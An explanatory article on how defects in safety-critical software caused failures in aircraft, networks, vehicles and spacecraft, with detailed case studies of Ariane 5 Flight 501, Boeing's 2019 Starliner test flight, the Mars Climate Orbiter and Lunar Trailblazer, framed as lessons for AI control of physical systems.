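# Software failures in power grids, internet services, cars and spacecraft, and what they teach about AI control of physical systems

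## What makes software safety-critical

Software is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage things they depend on. Aircraft, rockets, cars and power grids all run on such software. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US investigators' account on NTSB Reports (2025). JetBlue traced the movement to one of the computers that drive the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus then found that radiation could disrupt these computers when they ran software version L104, and that in the worst case the resulting movement could overload the airframe, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The investigators'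 preliminary account lists the software design only as a possible contributing factor.

Whether software is safety-critical depends on the job it does. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure when required would be catastrophic. The same mistake can therefore be trivial in one system and deadly in another. A slight clock drift would go unnoticed in a word processor, but in a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia, it put the calculated position of an incoming missile off by 687 metres. The battery did not fire, and the missile killed 28 US soldiers, according to Embedded Artistry's list of software accidents.

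Email and cloud computing are now safety-critical because of who relies on them. In November 2026 a fault in Microsoft's network cut off Outlook and Teams for millions of people. Some police forces could not take crime reports online and told the public to telephone, and Irish doctors had to use paper prescriptions, according to Axadle's *Microsoft says network capacity upgrade caused outage*. The same week, an overloaded telecoms network forced US authorities to hold all departing flights on the ground for more than four hours, with over 3,500 aircraft already in the air. Officials told the Los Angeles Times' *Is everything just broken?* (2026) that neither outage showed signs of an attack. Telephones, paper and skilled controllers substituted for the failed systems. But if a hospital or police force no longer maintains its fallbacks, its email provider becomes part of its safety system,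 and the provider may not know this because it sells the same service to everyone.

### From defect to failure

A defect is a mistake in code, configuration or requirements. A failure occurs when a system stops doing what its users need. A defect can exist for years before it causes a failure, and some defects never cause one.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard account of what happens in between, a chain that runs from fault to error to failure. A fault can be a defect or an outside event such as a burst of radiation. An error is a wrong value or state inside the system. Suppose a car's software computes speed wrongly at one wheel rotation rate. When the wheel turns at that rate, a wrong speed appears in memory. If a fresh reading overwrites the wrong speed before any other routine uses it, nothing happens.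 If the cruise control reads it first, the car accelerates, and the error has become a failure. A defect like this one, which stays harmless until rare conditions trigger it, is called a latent defect.

On this account, an outside event can do harm only if the system already has a weakness that lets it. The A320 is an example. Airbus blamed intense solar radiation, but most of the specialists whose views SIDC reports think a cosmic ray is more likely, since no solar proton storm was under way at the time. The distinction matters little for the software, because particles from space strike aircraft computers either way and designers have to keep a corrupted value from reaching the elevator.

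Avižienis and colleagues also point out that a system can fail by departing from its specification or by following a specification that did not describe what was needed. Engineers look for the first kind of failure through verification, which means checking that a system meets its written requirements, and for the second through validation, which means checking that those requirements are right for the real world. Suppose a braking system is required to apply full force to the wheels whenever the driver presses the pedal hard. A program can pass every verification test against that requirement and still lock the wheels on ice. Only validation could catch the mistake, and only if someone considered icy roads.

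### How software differs from hardware

Software does not wear out, so nearly every software problem comes from a mistake that people made while designing or writing it. A bearing, by comparison, often gives some warning through noise or heat as it wears, and an engineer who has tested a few hundred bearings can estimate how long the next one will last. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, says that software fails without advance warning. Programs branch, executing different instructions for different inputs, and a defect can go unnoticed in a rarely used branch until long after the product has gone on sale.

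Changes to software can introduce defects, even though software does not wear out with age. The FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those 242 (79 percent), the defect was introduced by a change made after the product's first release. These figures are old and cover only one industry, but the A320 episode fits the same pattern. According to ch-aviation (2025), the software fix essentially reversed a recent update.

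Another difference is that every copy of a program is exact, defects included, whereas a factory that makes 6,000 valves will make many sound ones and some weak ones that fail at different times. An incident on one JetBlue flight therefore put about 6,000 jets (Kammel and Philip, 2025) under suspicion, and European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. Corrections can also be copied exactly, and installing this one took a few hours at most on the newer aircraft.

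Testing is weaker for software mainly because software lacks continuity. If a beam holds 10 tonnes and holds 20 tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold 15, because a small change to a physical thing usually has a small effect. A program may take one branch if two values match and another if they differ, so changing one character of the input can change everything that follows. On 28 August 2023 the UK's air traffic control system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Independent reported that the route contained two waypoints with the same code, DVL, one for Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other for Deauville in France. Flight plans were routine input, but this one stopped the system for hours.

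### Race conditions

One kind of latent defect turns up often enough to need its own explanation. A race condition is a defect whose effect depends on the order in which two simultaneous processes act. Imagine that a grid control room keeps a record of the load on a substation, which now stands at 100 megawatts. Process A has to add 10 megawatts and process B has to add 20. Each reads the record, does the sum and writes the result back:

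```
A reads the record: 100
B reads the record: 100
A writes 100 + 10 = 110
B writes 100 + 20 = 120
```

The total should be 130. B used a number that went out of date before B finished, so it overwrote A's update. Either process always gives the correct answer when run alone.

These two reads and two writes can happen in six different orders. Two of them give 130, because one process finishes before the other starts, and the other four lose an update. The defect is hard to find by testing because the bad orders occur only when both processes update the record at almost the same time. If each process updates the record once a second, at a random moment, and each update takes a millionth of a second, the two will collide about once in six days. A four-hour test has roughly a 3 percent chance of exposing the problem, and if it does, a second run will almost certainly pass. The usual fix is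 a lock, which makes the second process wait until the first has finished. Programmers have to remember to use the lock everywhere the code changes the record.

Ford recalled 4.4 million trucks, vans and SUVs in 2026 over this kind of race condition. The module that runs a trailer's lights starts up at the same time as a control signal for the vehicle's internal data network. If the two act in the wrong order, the module has power but cannot communicate, and the trailer loses its brake lights and turn signals, and on some versions its brakes. The defect affects an estimated 1 percent of the vehicles, and nobody has linked an accident to it, according to Fleet Maintenance's *Ford recalls 4.4 million trucks, vans, SUVs over trailer software glitch*.

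### Redundancy, and two ways it breaks down

Engineers have long dealt with unreliable parts through redundancy, using duplicate equipment or software that takes over when the first copy fails. If a computer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and a second one fails independently at the same rate, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

That calculation holds only if the two computers fail independently. A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several copies that were meant to be independent. Suppose that 1 percent of the first computer's failures come from something that also disables the second. The chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 10 million per hour, a thousand times higher than calculated. For software the share can be far higher than 1 percent, since a backup that runs the same program on the same input will do the same thing.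 The UK's flight-planning system had a backup, which received the same flight plan with the same two waypoints named DVL and also stopped. The failure affected over 700,000 passengers, according to About Manchester. Under the FAA's guidance, a set of failures counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The guidance lists mistakes in requirements, design and implementation among the possible common causes.

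Failures can also cascade, which means that the effects of one part failing, such as shifted load, make the next part fail. If three power lines can each carry 100 megawatts and are each carrying 80, the loss of one forces the other two to carry 120 each, and they fail as well. Had each line been carrying 60, the other two would have carried 90 each and kept working. Three lines therefore protect against the loss of one only while they have enough spare capacity, and operators are always under pressure to use that capacity. Something similar seems to have happened in the US air traffic network in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Overloaded network that grounded US flights*, some equipment was already running over capacity, and once data overwhelmed it, the failure spread to the backbone that carries controllers' voice and radar links. A later account, *Wave of global tech outages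 fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), traces the start of the failure to a single faulty router in Arkansas.

### Failure-rate targets and standards

No machine can be guaranteed never to fail, so regulators limit how often it may fail. In aviation, the permitted rate falls as the consequences become more severe. Under the FAA's guidance, a "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" one, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, may occur at most once in 10 million hours. A "catastrophic" one, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, may occur no more than about once in a billion hours. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

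The famous 10⁻⁹ has a rather homely origin, which the FAA sets out in an appendix. British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Later they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 distinct ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe, and divided the budget equally among them:

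10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The resulting limit is less demanding than it sounds for a large fleet. If 6,000 jets each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 18 million hours in total. One failure condition exactly at the limit would then occur about once in 55 years, but a hundred such conditions would cause almost two catastrophes a year. The FAA therefore warns that the figures are not accident-rate goals. It keeps them because aircraft designed with them, along with a good deal of engineering judgment, have proved acceptably safe.

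Software fits awkwardly into this scheme. The FAA meant the numbers for hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as worn pumps and broken wires, and no feasible amount of testing can show that a program meets 10⁻⁹. Regulators therefore look at how developers wrote and checked the software, and demand stricter work where a failure would do more harm. Three standards spell this out:

- IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels, each with its own range of permitted failure rates.
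- DO-178C, the standard for software on aircraft, has five levels, which depend on the worst effect a failure could have, and asks for more evidence of careful development at each higher level.
- ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars, and grades each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the driving situation arises and how well the driver could still control the car.

### Why the defects survived

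The European space programme, Boeing, Amazon, Toyota and Waymo had money, expert staff and every reason to avoid a lost rocket, a stranded spacecraft, a worldwide outage or a recall. Most of them knew the methods described above, and some had helped to develop them. They still had failures, although experts still dispute whether software caused the harm in Toyota's case.

How to prevent the next software failure depends on why the last defect reached service. If someone skipped a step that the profession already knew to be necessary, such as a full test or an independent review, more discipline and a larger budget should prevent the next failure. If the dangerous conditions lay outside anything the engineers had written down or thought to try, a team that carried out every step perfectly would also have missed the defect. The second possibility is more worrying for anyone who plans to put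 an AI system in charge of a physical process, where the conditions are even harder to list in advance. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the fatal overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, warned that accidents are seldom simple and usually involve technical, human, organisational and regulatory causes at once. Both explanations may therefore hold in a single case, and telling them apart requires following each defect through the checks it passed.

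## The Ariane 5 rocket (1996)

The European Space Agency (ESA) developed the Ariane 5 rocket to succeed Ariane 4. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, it broke up about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. Nobody was on board, but the failure cost about 370 million dollars and delayed the programme by a year, according to *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996). ESA and CNES, the French space agency, appointed a board of nine experts to investigate, and the board published its report within seven weeks. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the loss to a number too large for the storage space reserved for it.

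The evidence for the technical sequence of the failure is unusually good. Searchers recovered both guidance units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators read the record of the failure from the units' memory. A simulation using the real trajectory then failed in the same way. People still dispute what kind of mistake led to the failure.

### The flight

Steering a rocket requires continuously measuring which way it is pointing. Ariane 5 did this with an inertial reference unit, which contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that turned their readings into angles and velocities. The unit sent these to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. The rocket carried two inertial units, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup.

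Before launch, each unit has to find which way is down and which way is north, using gravity and the Earth's rotation. This process, called alignment, assumes that the rocket is standing still. The calculation also produces the horizontal bias, a figure that indicates how precise the alignment is. The horizontal bias depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses, so it stays small while the rocket is on the pad.

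The units entered flight mode three seconds before H0, when the main engine's ignition sequence starts. The alignment program was set to run for another 50 seconds, so it was still active when the rocket lifted off at about H0 + 7 seconds. The flight was normal for half a minute. As the rocket gained horizontal speed, the alignment program treated that speed as a sensor error, and the horizontal bias grew.

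At H0 + 36.7 seconds the bias in the backup unit passed the largest value the program could store, and the unit shut down. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. As it failed, it sent out a diagnostic pattern meant to help engineers find the fault. The main computer processed the pattern as flight data indicating that the rocket had swung far out of its proper attitude. To correct this, the computer moved the booster nozzles as far as they would go, and then the main engine's nozzle.

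The rocket had been flying straight, so the correction turned it more than 20 degrees away from the airflow. At H0 + 39 seconds, eight seconds before the alignment program would have stopped by itself, the force of the air separated the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system, as designed, at an altitude of about 4 kilometres.

### A number too large for 16 bits

The program stored the horizontal bias as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that works like scientific notation and can represent values up to about 10³⁰⁸, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible patterns, about half of which represent negative numbers, so the format runs from −32,768 to 32,767. When a number is too large for the format, some processors store the wrong value and continue, but the one in Ariane's inertial unit signalled an error.

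The Inquiry Board published no values for the bias, but its other figures allow a rough reconstruction. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and it passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. Suppose that the bias grew steadily and in proportion to the velocity:

```
Ariane 5, 30 seconds after lift-off:  32,768
Ariane 4, 30 seconds after lift-off:  32,768 / 5      = about 6,550
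Ariane 4, 40 seconds after lift-off:  6,550 × 40 / 30 = about 8,740
```

On Ariane 4, alignment ended about 40 seconds into flight, when, by this estimate, the bias had reached only about a quarter of the limit. The real curves were surely less regular, but a margin like this would explain why the same conversion never failed on Ariane 4.

A programmer can protect a conversion by adding instructions that test the value first or deal with the error afterwards. The engineers analysed every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. But protection takes processor time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80 percent for the unit's computer, so they protected only four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they judged that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

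Partners at several levels of the project agreed to this choice. The board found no sign that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data. The source code didn't mention the reasons for leaving them unprotected, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble noticing the assumption. Colin O'Halloran, a member of the board, recalled the history slightly differently in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020), saying that the supplier had originally included a guard against the overflow and removed it to save processor time. Either way, the engineers had identified the dangerous conversion but wrongly concluded that it was safe.

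### Why alignment was still running

Alignment serves no purpose on Ariane 5 once the rocket has left the ground. The Inquiry Board found that it kept running because of a requirement more than ten years old. On Ariane 4, the inertial units entered flight mode nine seconds before launch, and five seconds before launch other events began that took several hours to reset. If controllers halted the countdown between those two points, they could restart it quickly as long as the units were still aligned. Realigning them took 45 minutes or more, and the launch window might close by then. The designers therefore kept alignment running for 50 seconds, long enough for the ground equipment to regain control of the rocket. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989.

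Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently, so the requirement no longer applied. Its engineers kept the feature so that both rockets would use the same software, presumably because they thought it unwise to change something that worked. The FDA's figures on medical recalls suggest that changing working software is indeed risky. But leaving the software unchanged did not keep it safe, because the rocket around it had changed. The board's first recommendation was to switch alignment off at lift-off and, more generally, to run no function in flight unless it is needed then.

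The calculation that overflowed may have been unnecessary even on Ariane 4. *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005) draws on O'Halloran's paper about the unit's earlier history. The quick realignment feature dated from a unit with mechanical gyroscopes. When engineers replaced these with laser gyroscopes, they rewrote the software in the programming language Ada and kept a step that probably made sense only for the mechanical version. O'Halloran also doubted that the Ariane 5 team could have known at that stage that quick realignment would be useless, because later design decisions may have made it useless.

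### Two units with the same defect

The backup could not take over because it had already failed. It had the same hardware and software as the active unit and was measuring the same motion, so it reached the same limit. Neither unit was broken, and Leveson points out in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that both shut down as their designers intended. If a unit detected any exception (an error signalled while the program runs), the specification required it to report the failure, save a record of it and stop its processor. A stopped unit is useless for the rest of the flight because recalculating the rocket's attitude is too difficult.

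This rule is reasonable for random hardware faults, which would probably leave the other unit healthy. The Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme had planned only for such faults and had treated software as correct until someone showed otherwise. As a result, an error in an unneeded calculation switched off two healthy units. The board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. If the units had worked this way, they could have abandoned the alignment and kept reporting the rocket's attitude.

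A third or fourth identical unit would have failed too. Le Lann argued that designers who use identical copies must either prove that the design contains no shared fault or use copies that differ from one another. Different copies are expensive and offer only partial protection. The engineer Marin David Condic, quoted in Garlington's *Ariane-5* (1997), noted that copies that follow the same bad requirement will all do the wrong thing. In experiments, independently written programs have also contained some of the same mistakes.

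Le Lann also criticised the design of the main computer, which had no separate route for error messages and did not check whether incoming data made sense. Checking the data there would have used none of the inertial units' limited processor time, but it would not have saved this flight by itself, because the main computer would still have had no attitude data to steer by.

### What the tests left out

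Engineers tested the inertial unit rigorously, in environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so tests against those requirements did not cover it. The unit passed verification, but nobody had validated the requirements against the flight the rocket would make. Engineers could have run a suitable test on the ground, using a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and artificial signals to replace the accelerometer readings. The Inquiry Board concluded that this test would have exposed the failure.

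There was another opportunity at the facility where engineers simulated complete flights with much of the real equipment connected. The original plan was to include the inertial units, feeding artificial sensor signals into their real electronics and software. In 1992 the project decided to use a software model of the units instead, for four reasons:

- The units should already have passed all the necessary tests on their own.
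- The artificial signals were not precise enough for judging how accurately the rocket would navigate.
- Engineers could simulate failures of the unit only with a model.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6, which made them hard to connect.

The board agreed that these arguments were technically valid but still thought the decision was risky. Engineers could have established the precision of the guidance separately, through analysis and computer simulation, but they needed the real unit to see how its software would behave during an Ariane 5 flight. A model of the unit would have missed the overflow because its programmers did not know about it.

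The first reason was the most damaging. The full simulations used the Ariane 5 trajectory but left out the real unit because it had passed its own tests, which did not include that trajectory. The project's reviewers dealt with thousands of other problems but did not notice this gap.

The Ariane 5 failure therefore resulted more from a skipped step than from an unforeseeable danger. The engineers had the trajectory data, knew that the conversion could overflow and had once planned a test that could have revealed the problem. More discipline might not have prevented the failure, though, because they had technical reasons for each omission. Someone would have had to question several agreed decisions together.

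### The dispute over the lesson

The Inquiry Board blamed specification and design errors in the unit's software. Software researchers soon offered other diagnoses, which Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, grouped by profession: a programming error, a design error, a failure to analyse changed requirements, inadequate testing and poor project management. He thought all of them were valid and added his own, a failure of risk management. Leaving the bias unprotected was the right decision when the engineers made it, but it became wrong when the rocket changed, and nobody reviewed it.

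Le Lann denied that the software was at fault. He argued that the range of the horizontal bias depends on the rocket's speed, a matter of physics that programmers cannot be expected to settle. If engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16 bits of storage, the flight would have failed in the same way. He later named a single root cause, the failure to specify that alignment should stop at lift-off. In *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, he noted that the next two Ariane 5 flights succeeded with alignment switched off after lift-off.

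His argument about the chip is persuasive, but the argument for a single cause is weaker. Switching off alignment, protecting the variable, and letting the unit continue after the error would each have prevented the failure. Dewar, an advocate of the Ada language, argued more generally that a disaster like this is a chain of events and that fixing any one of them would have prevented it.

The best-known argument concerns reuse. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, held that the original analysis had been correct for Ariane 4 and that the mistake was to reuse the software without a precise statement of the conditions it depended on. Their remedy was a contract, a set of conditions written into the code itself. One kind of condition, called a precondition, states what must be true before a routine runs. For the conversion they proposed this:

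```
require
    horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

A computer can check such a condition automatically during testing. It could also check it in flight, though Jézéquel and Meyer accepted that the limit on processor time would probably have ruled this out. They put most weight on human review, arguing that contracts would have been the quality team's main concern and that any competent team would have checked whether Ariane 5 satisfied them. They concluded that contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash.

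Garlington (1997), who had written flight-control software for military aircraft, replied in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. The engineers had considered an overflow of the bias so unlikely that they left it unprotected, and he saw little reason to think they would have written a contract for it. If they had, they might have written the wrong one. Jézéquel and Meyer's example takes an integer as its input, but the failure happened while the program was converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the check would have come too late. The example also sets no lower limit, although a large negative number would overflow too.

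A programmer could also write the wrong maximum into the contract, because programs often rescale a number when they convert it. In Garlington's example, a bias of 25 is converted to 32,767, the largest 16-bit integer. The correct maximum would then be 25, and a contract that used 32,767 would miss the overflow.

Even with a correct contract, a reviewer would have needed to know the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the partners had left out of the unit's requirements. Automatic checks during testing would also have needed that trajectory, but no test ran the real unit through it. Garlington added that turning the checks off for flight changes the program's timing, so tests could miss a race condition. He thought a full system test was the better remedy, and it would have worked without any change to the code.

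Jézéquel, who published Dewar's objections alongside his own answer to Garlington, replied that he and Meyer had never claimed that contracts were either sufficient or necessary. He wrote that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing the component in a new setting. This claim is more modest than "probably" and easier to defend. The Inquiry Board had found that a declaration of the unit's operating limits would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Such a declaration could just as well be an ordinary document. It would also have had to cover the whole unit because, as David Gillon objected in an exchange with Meyer (Meyer and Gillon, 2000), the project reused the complete inertial system and not a single routine.

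Garlington's argument is stronger for this flight. A contract states what its author believes, and the people who would have written this one believed that the bias would stay small. Automatic code analysis depends less on such beliefs. Cousot and Cousot (2001), in *Verification of Embedded Software*, report that a program that examines code without running it found the origin of the Ariane error after the accident. Before the accident, though, a warning from such a tool would have pointed to a conversion that the engineers had already examined and judged safe.

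## Boeing's Starliner test flight (2019)

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA, the US space agency. On 20 December 2019 an Atlas V rocket launched it on its first orbital test, with nobody on board. The launch went well, but a wrong clock setting kept the capsule from reaching the station. While it was in orbit, engineers found a second defect that could have wrecked it on the way home. Both defects were at interfaces, the places where two parts of a system exchange data or hand over control.

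### A clock 11 hours ahead

The Atlas V released Starliner before it had reached a stable orbit, so the capsule had to fire its own engines about half an hour after lift-off to enter one. It timed this burn with a mission timer, which it set by reading the time from the rocket's computer. NASA explained in March 2020 that the rocket sets the correct launch time only in the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown. Starliner should have waited until then to read the time, but its code left out that condition. John Mulholland, Boeing's manager for the programme, said in The Space Review's *Starliner software setback* that the capsule therefore read the wrong time and set its timer 11 hours ahead.

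According to that timer, the moment for the burn had passed many hours earlier, so the software skipped it. The capsule fired its small thrusters as if it were in another phase of the flight and used a lot of propellant. Ten thrusters failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

Controllers in Houston tried to order the burn by radio but could not get a steady connection. Starliner had trouble locking on to NASA's relay satellites 37 times in two days, 36 of them over northern Europe or Russia, according to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*. Investigators later blamed radio interference. Controllers eventually got the capsule into orbit, but it no longer had enough propellant to reach the station. It landed in New Mexico on 22 December.

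### The wrong thruster map

Starliner consists of a crew module, which returns to Earth, and a service module, which holds most of the thrusters and burns up in the atmosphere. While the two are attached, computers in the crew module control the service module's thrusters. After they separate, a controller on the service module takes over and steers it away from the crew module.

To do this, the software needs a "jet map", which identifies the thrusters and valves. The map for the separated service module differs from the map for the whole spacecraft, but the software used the whole-spacecraft map for both. Boeing managers said that the service module could have bumped into the crew module, making it wobble or damaging its heat shield. Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, saw "the potential for a catastrophic spacecraft failure". Boeing said in a written statement that the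 outcome was unclear.

Engineers found this defect because the timer failure led them to recheck the software for other phases of the flight. They sent the capsule a correction about three hours before landing, SpaceNews reported. Jim Chilton, a senior vice president at Boeing, doubted that they would have found the defect otherwise. If the clock had been right, Starliner might have docked and returned with the wrong map.

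### Why the tests missed both defects

A simulation of the flight from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. Boeing's engineers thought it made more sense to split the mission into segments and test each one many times. Their joint simulations with United Launch Alliance, which operates the Atlas V, stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket. Mulholland said that running the joint simulation "a number of minutes longer" would have exposed the clock error.

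When a mission is tested in segments, both tests can miss an error that is made in one segment and does harm in the next. For example, a simulation that begins after separation needs a starting time on the clock, and whoever sets it up will naturally enter the right one, so the simulation won't reveal a clock error made before separation.

Testing missed the jet map error for a different reason. The service module's controller came from an earlier design, and the documents describing its interface with the rest of the spacecraft listed only one map. When engineers tested this part of the software, the real controller was in New Mexico for thruster firings, so they used an emulator, which imitates the hardware. The emulator did not have the correct map either. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory, and engineers used it to find the defect and check the correction.

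A 25-hour simulation with the same emulator would still have missed the wrong map. The Ariane 5 project left a similar gap in its testing when it replaced the real guidance unit with a software model. An end-to-end test therefore depends on how closely its equipment matches the real hardware, and a single run covers only one version of the flight. Boeing had reasons to run many short tests, but it also needed at least one long one. After the flight, it set aside $410 million, largely to pay for a possible second test flight.

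### What the review found

Mulholland denied that his team had taken shortcuts and said it had done "an abundance of testing". But NASA said in a statement, reproduced in Orbiter.ch Space News' *NASA Shares Initial Findings from Boeing Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), that Boeing's quality processes had many chances to catch the defects, and that only action from the ground had prevented the loss of the capsule in both cases.

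A joint NASA and Boeing team reported 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing, according to GeekWire. By July 2020 the team had made 80 recommendations, which a NASA release in *CST-100 Update* (2020) divides into five groups:

| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Processes and operations, such as who must attend reviews | 35 |
| Testing and simulation | 21 |
| Requirements | 10 |
| The software itself | 7 |
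| Organisational changes and hardware | 7 |

The two defects were easy to correct, but most of the recommendations concerned how Boeing wrote, reviewed and tested software, because weaknesses there could have let other defects through. Douglas Loverro, then NASA's head of human spaceflight, said in Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* that nobody knew whether the software contained two errors or many hundred. Boeing began rechecking about a million lines of code. By the end of February 2020 it had checked all but some of the simplest parts and found a few more gaps in testing, but no more defects.

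Loverro also admitted that NASA's oversight had been insufficient. The agency had reportedly dropped a thorough review of Boeing's workplace culture because of the cost, although it had carried one out at SpaceX, the other company building a capsule for its astronauts. After the flight, NASA decided to place staff with Boeing's software team and audit more of the code. A separate NASA inquiry recommended that the agency approve contractors' plans for testing safety hazards before the tests begin.

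The review team also called for a full "run for record" test before every flight, using as much flight hardware as possible. In 2021 Boeing and NASA ran one that began 26 hours before the simulated launch and continued through docking to landing, according to SciTechDaily. It therefore included the period when the first capsule had read the wrong time. Starliner reached the station on its next test flight, in May 2022.

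### The later thruster failures

Starliner's later problems were mainly in its hardware. Valves stuck before a planned launch in 2021, and three thrusters failed on the 2022 flight. In June 2024, on the first flight with astronauts, several thrusters failed near the space station, and the capsule could not be fully controlled for a time. NASA brought the capsule back without the two astronauts, who returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. NASA attributes the 2024 failures to heat around the thrusters and features of their design. It plans an uncrewed flight for December 2026 or January 2027 and hopes to fly astronauts again by 2028.

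The ten thruster failures in 2019 may still have been a warning about weaknesses in the thrusters themselves. The clock error was an obvious explanation for the failures, and it may have drawn attention away from those weaknesses. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in February 2026 that investigations of the first two test flights often stopped at the direct cause of a problem.

### Pounds and newtons at Mars

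A written interface specification is not enough if nobody checks that both sides follow it. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter this way on 23 September 1999. The spacecraft cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. Lockheed Martin built it, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it.

The orbiter used spinning flywheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array tended to turn the spacecraft, and the flywheels had to absorb that rotation. When they approached their limit, thrusters fired so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off course, and the navigators had to allow for this.

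The size of such a nudge is its impulse, which is force multiplied by time. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that Lockheed Martin's software on the ground gave the impulse in pound-force seconds. The specification required newton seconds, and JPL's software treated the figures as newton seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so for a firing of one pound-force second:

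```
true impulse:                    1 lbf·s = 4.45 N·s
figure in the file:              1
impulse used in navigation:      1 N·s
missing:                         4.45 - 1 = 3.45 N·s
```

The navigators were therefore allowing for less than a quarter of each nudge. The orbiter weighed 629 kilograms at launch, so the missing 3.45 newton seconds would change its speed by about 5.5 millimetres per second. Over 100 days, ignoring gravity and corrections, that adds up to about 47 kilometres. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel out the effect of sunlight, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

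JPL kept re-estimating the course from radio signals, which should have revealed the error. But the navigators were measuring the Doppler shift, a change in the signal's frequency caused only by motion towards or away from Earth. Most of the thrust was at right angles to that line, so it barely showed in the data.

For the first four months, faults in the files' format kept the navigators from using them. They started using the files in April 1999 and could see within about a week that the files understated the effect of the firings. They discussed this by email but did not file a formal problem report. The spacecraft's own software used the right units and sent correct figures to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of those figures until long after launch.

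The orbiter was supposed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars on arrival, and it could survive a pass as low as 80. The estimates fell as it approached:

| Time of estimate | Lowest altitude on arrival |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, 15 September | 226 km |
| The following week | 150–170 km |
| One hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

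The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the spacecraft's path but had not prepared one. The spacecraft either broke up in the atmosphere or flew on into orbit around the Sun.

The investigation board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. Such a test would have needed to check the result against an independent calculation, because a figure 4.45 times too small can still look reasonable.

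### Solar panels facing away from the Sun

A reversed sign contributed to the more recent loss of Lunar Trailblazer, a 72-million-dollar probe that NASA launched on 26 February 2025 to map water on the Moon. NASA lost contact with it the next day. The software had pointed the probe's solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun, according to findings that NPR (2026) obtained through a freedom of information request.

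NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) traced the error to the direction of an axis. Engineers describe a rotation by choosing an axis and deciding which direction around it is positive. The interface document for the panels defined positive as clockwise. Lockheed Martin's engineers, who also built this spacecraft, defined the axis in the flight software as pointing out of the spacecraft instead of into it, which made positive anticlockwise. A panel that needed to turn 90 degrees clockwise to face the Sun would instead turn 90 degrees anticlockwise and face directly away.

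Before launch, the engineers sent commands to the panel motors and confirmed that they turned as the document said. Someone noticed that the two panels rotated in opposite directions, but the team closed the query with a note that the software allowed for this. The error was in the software rather than the motors, and nobody ran the final software with the real panels, although the project had listed that test as mandatory. Shortly before shipping the probe, the team loaded new settings for its safe mode, a basic state that a spacecraft enters when something goes wrong. They ran a shortened test, but by then the panels could not move.

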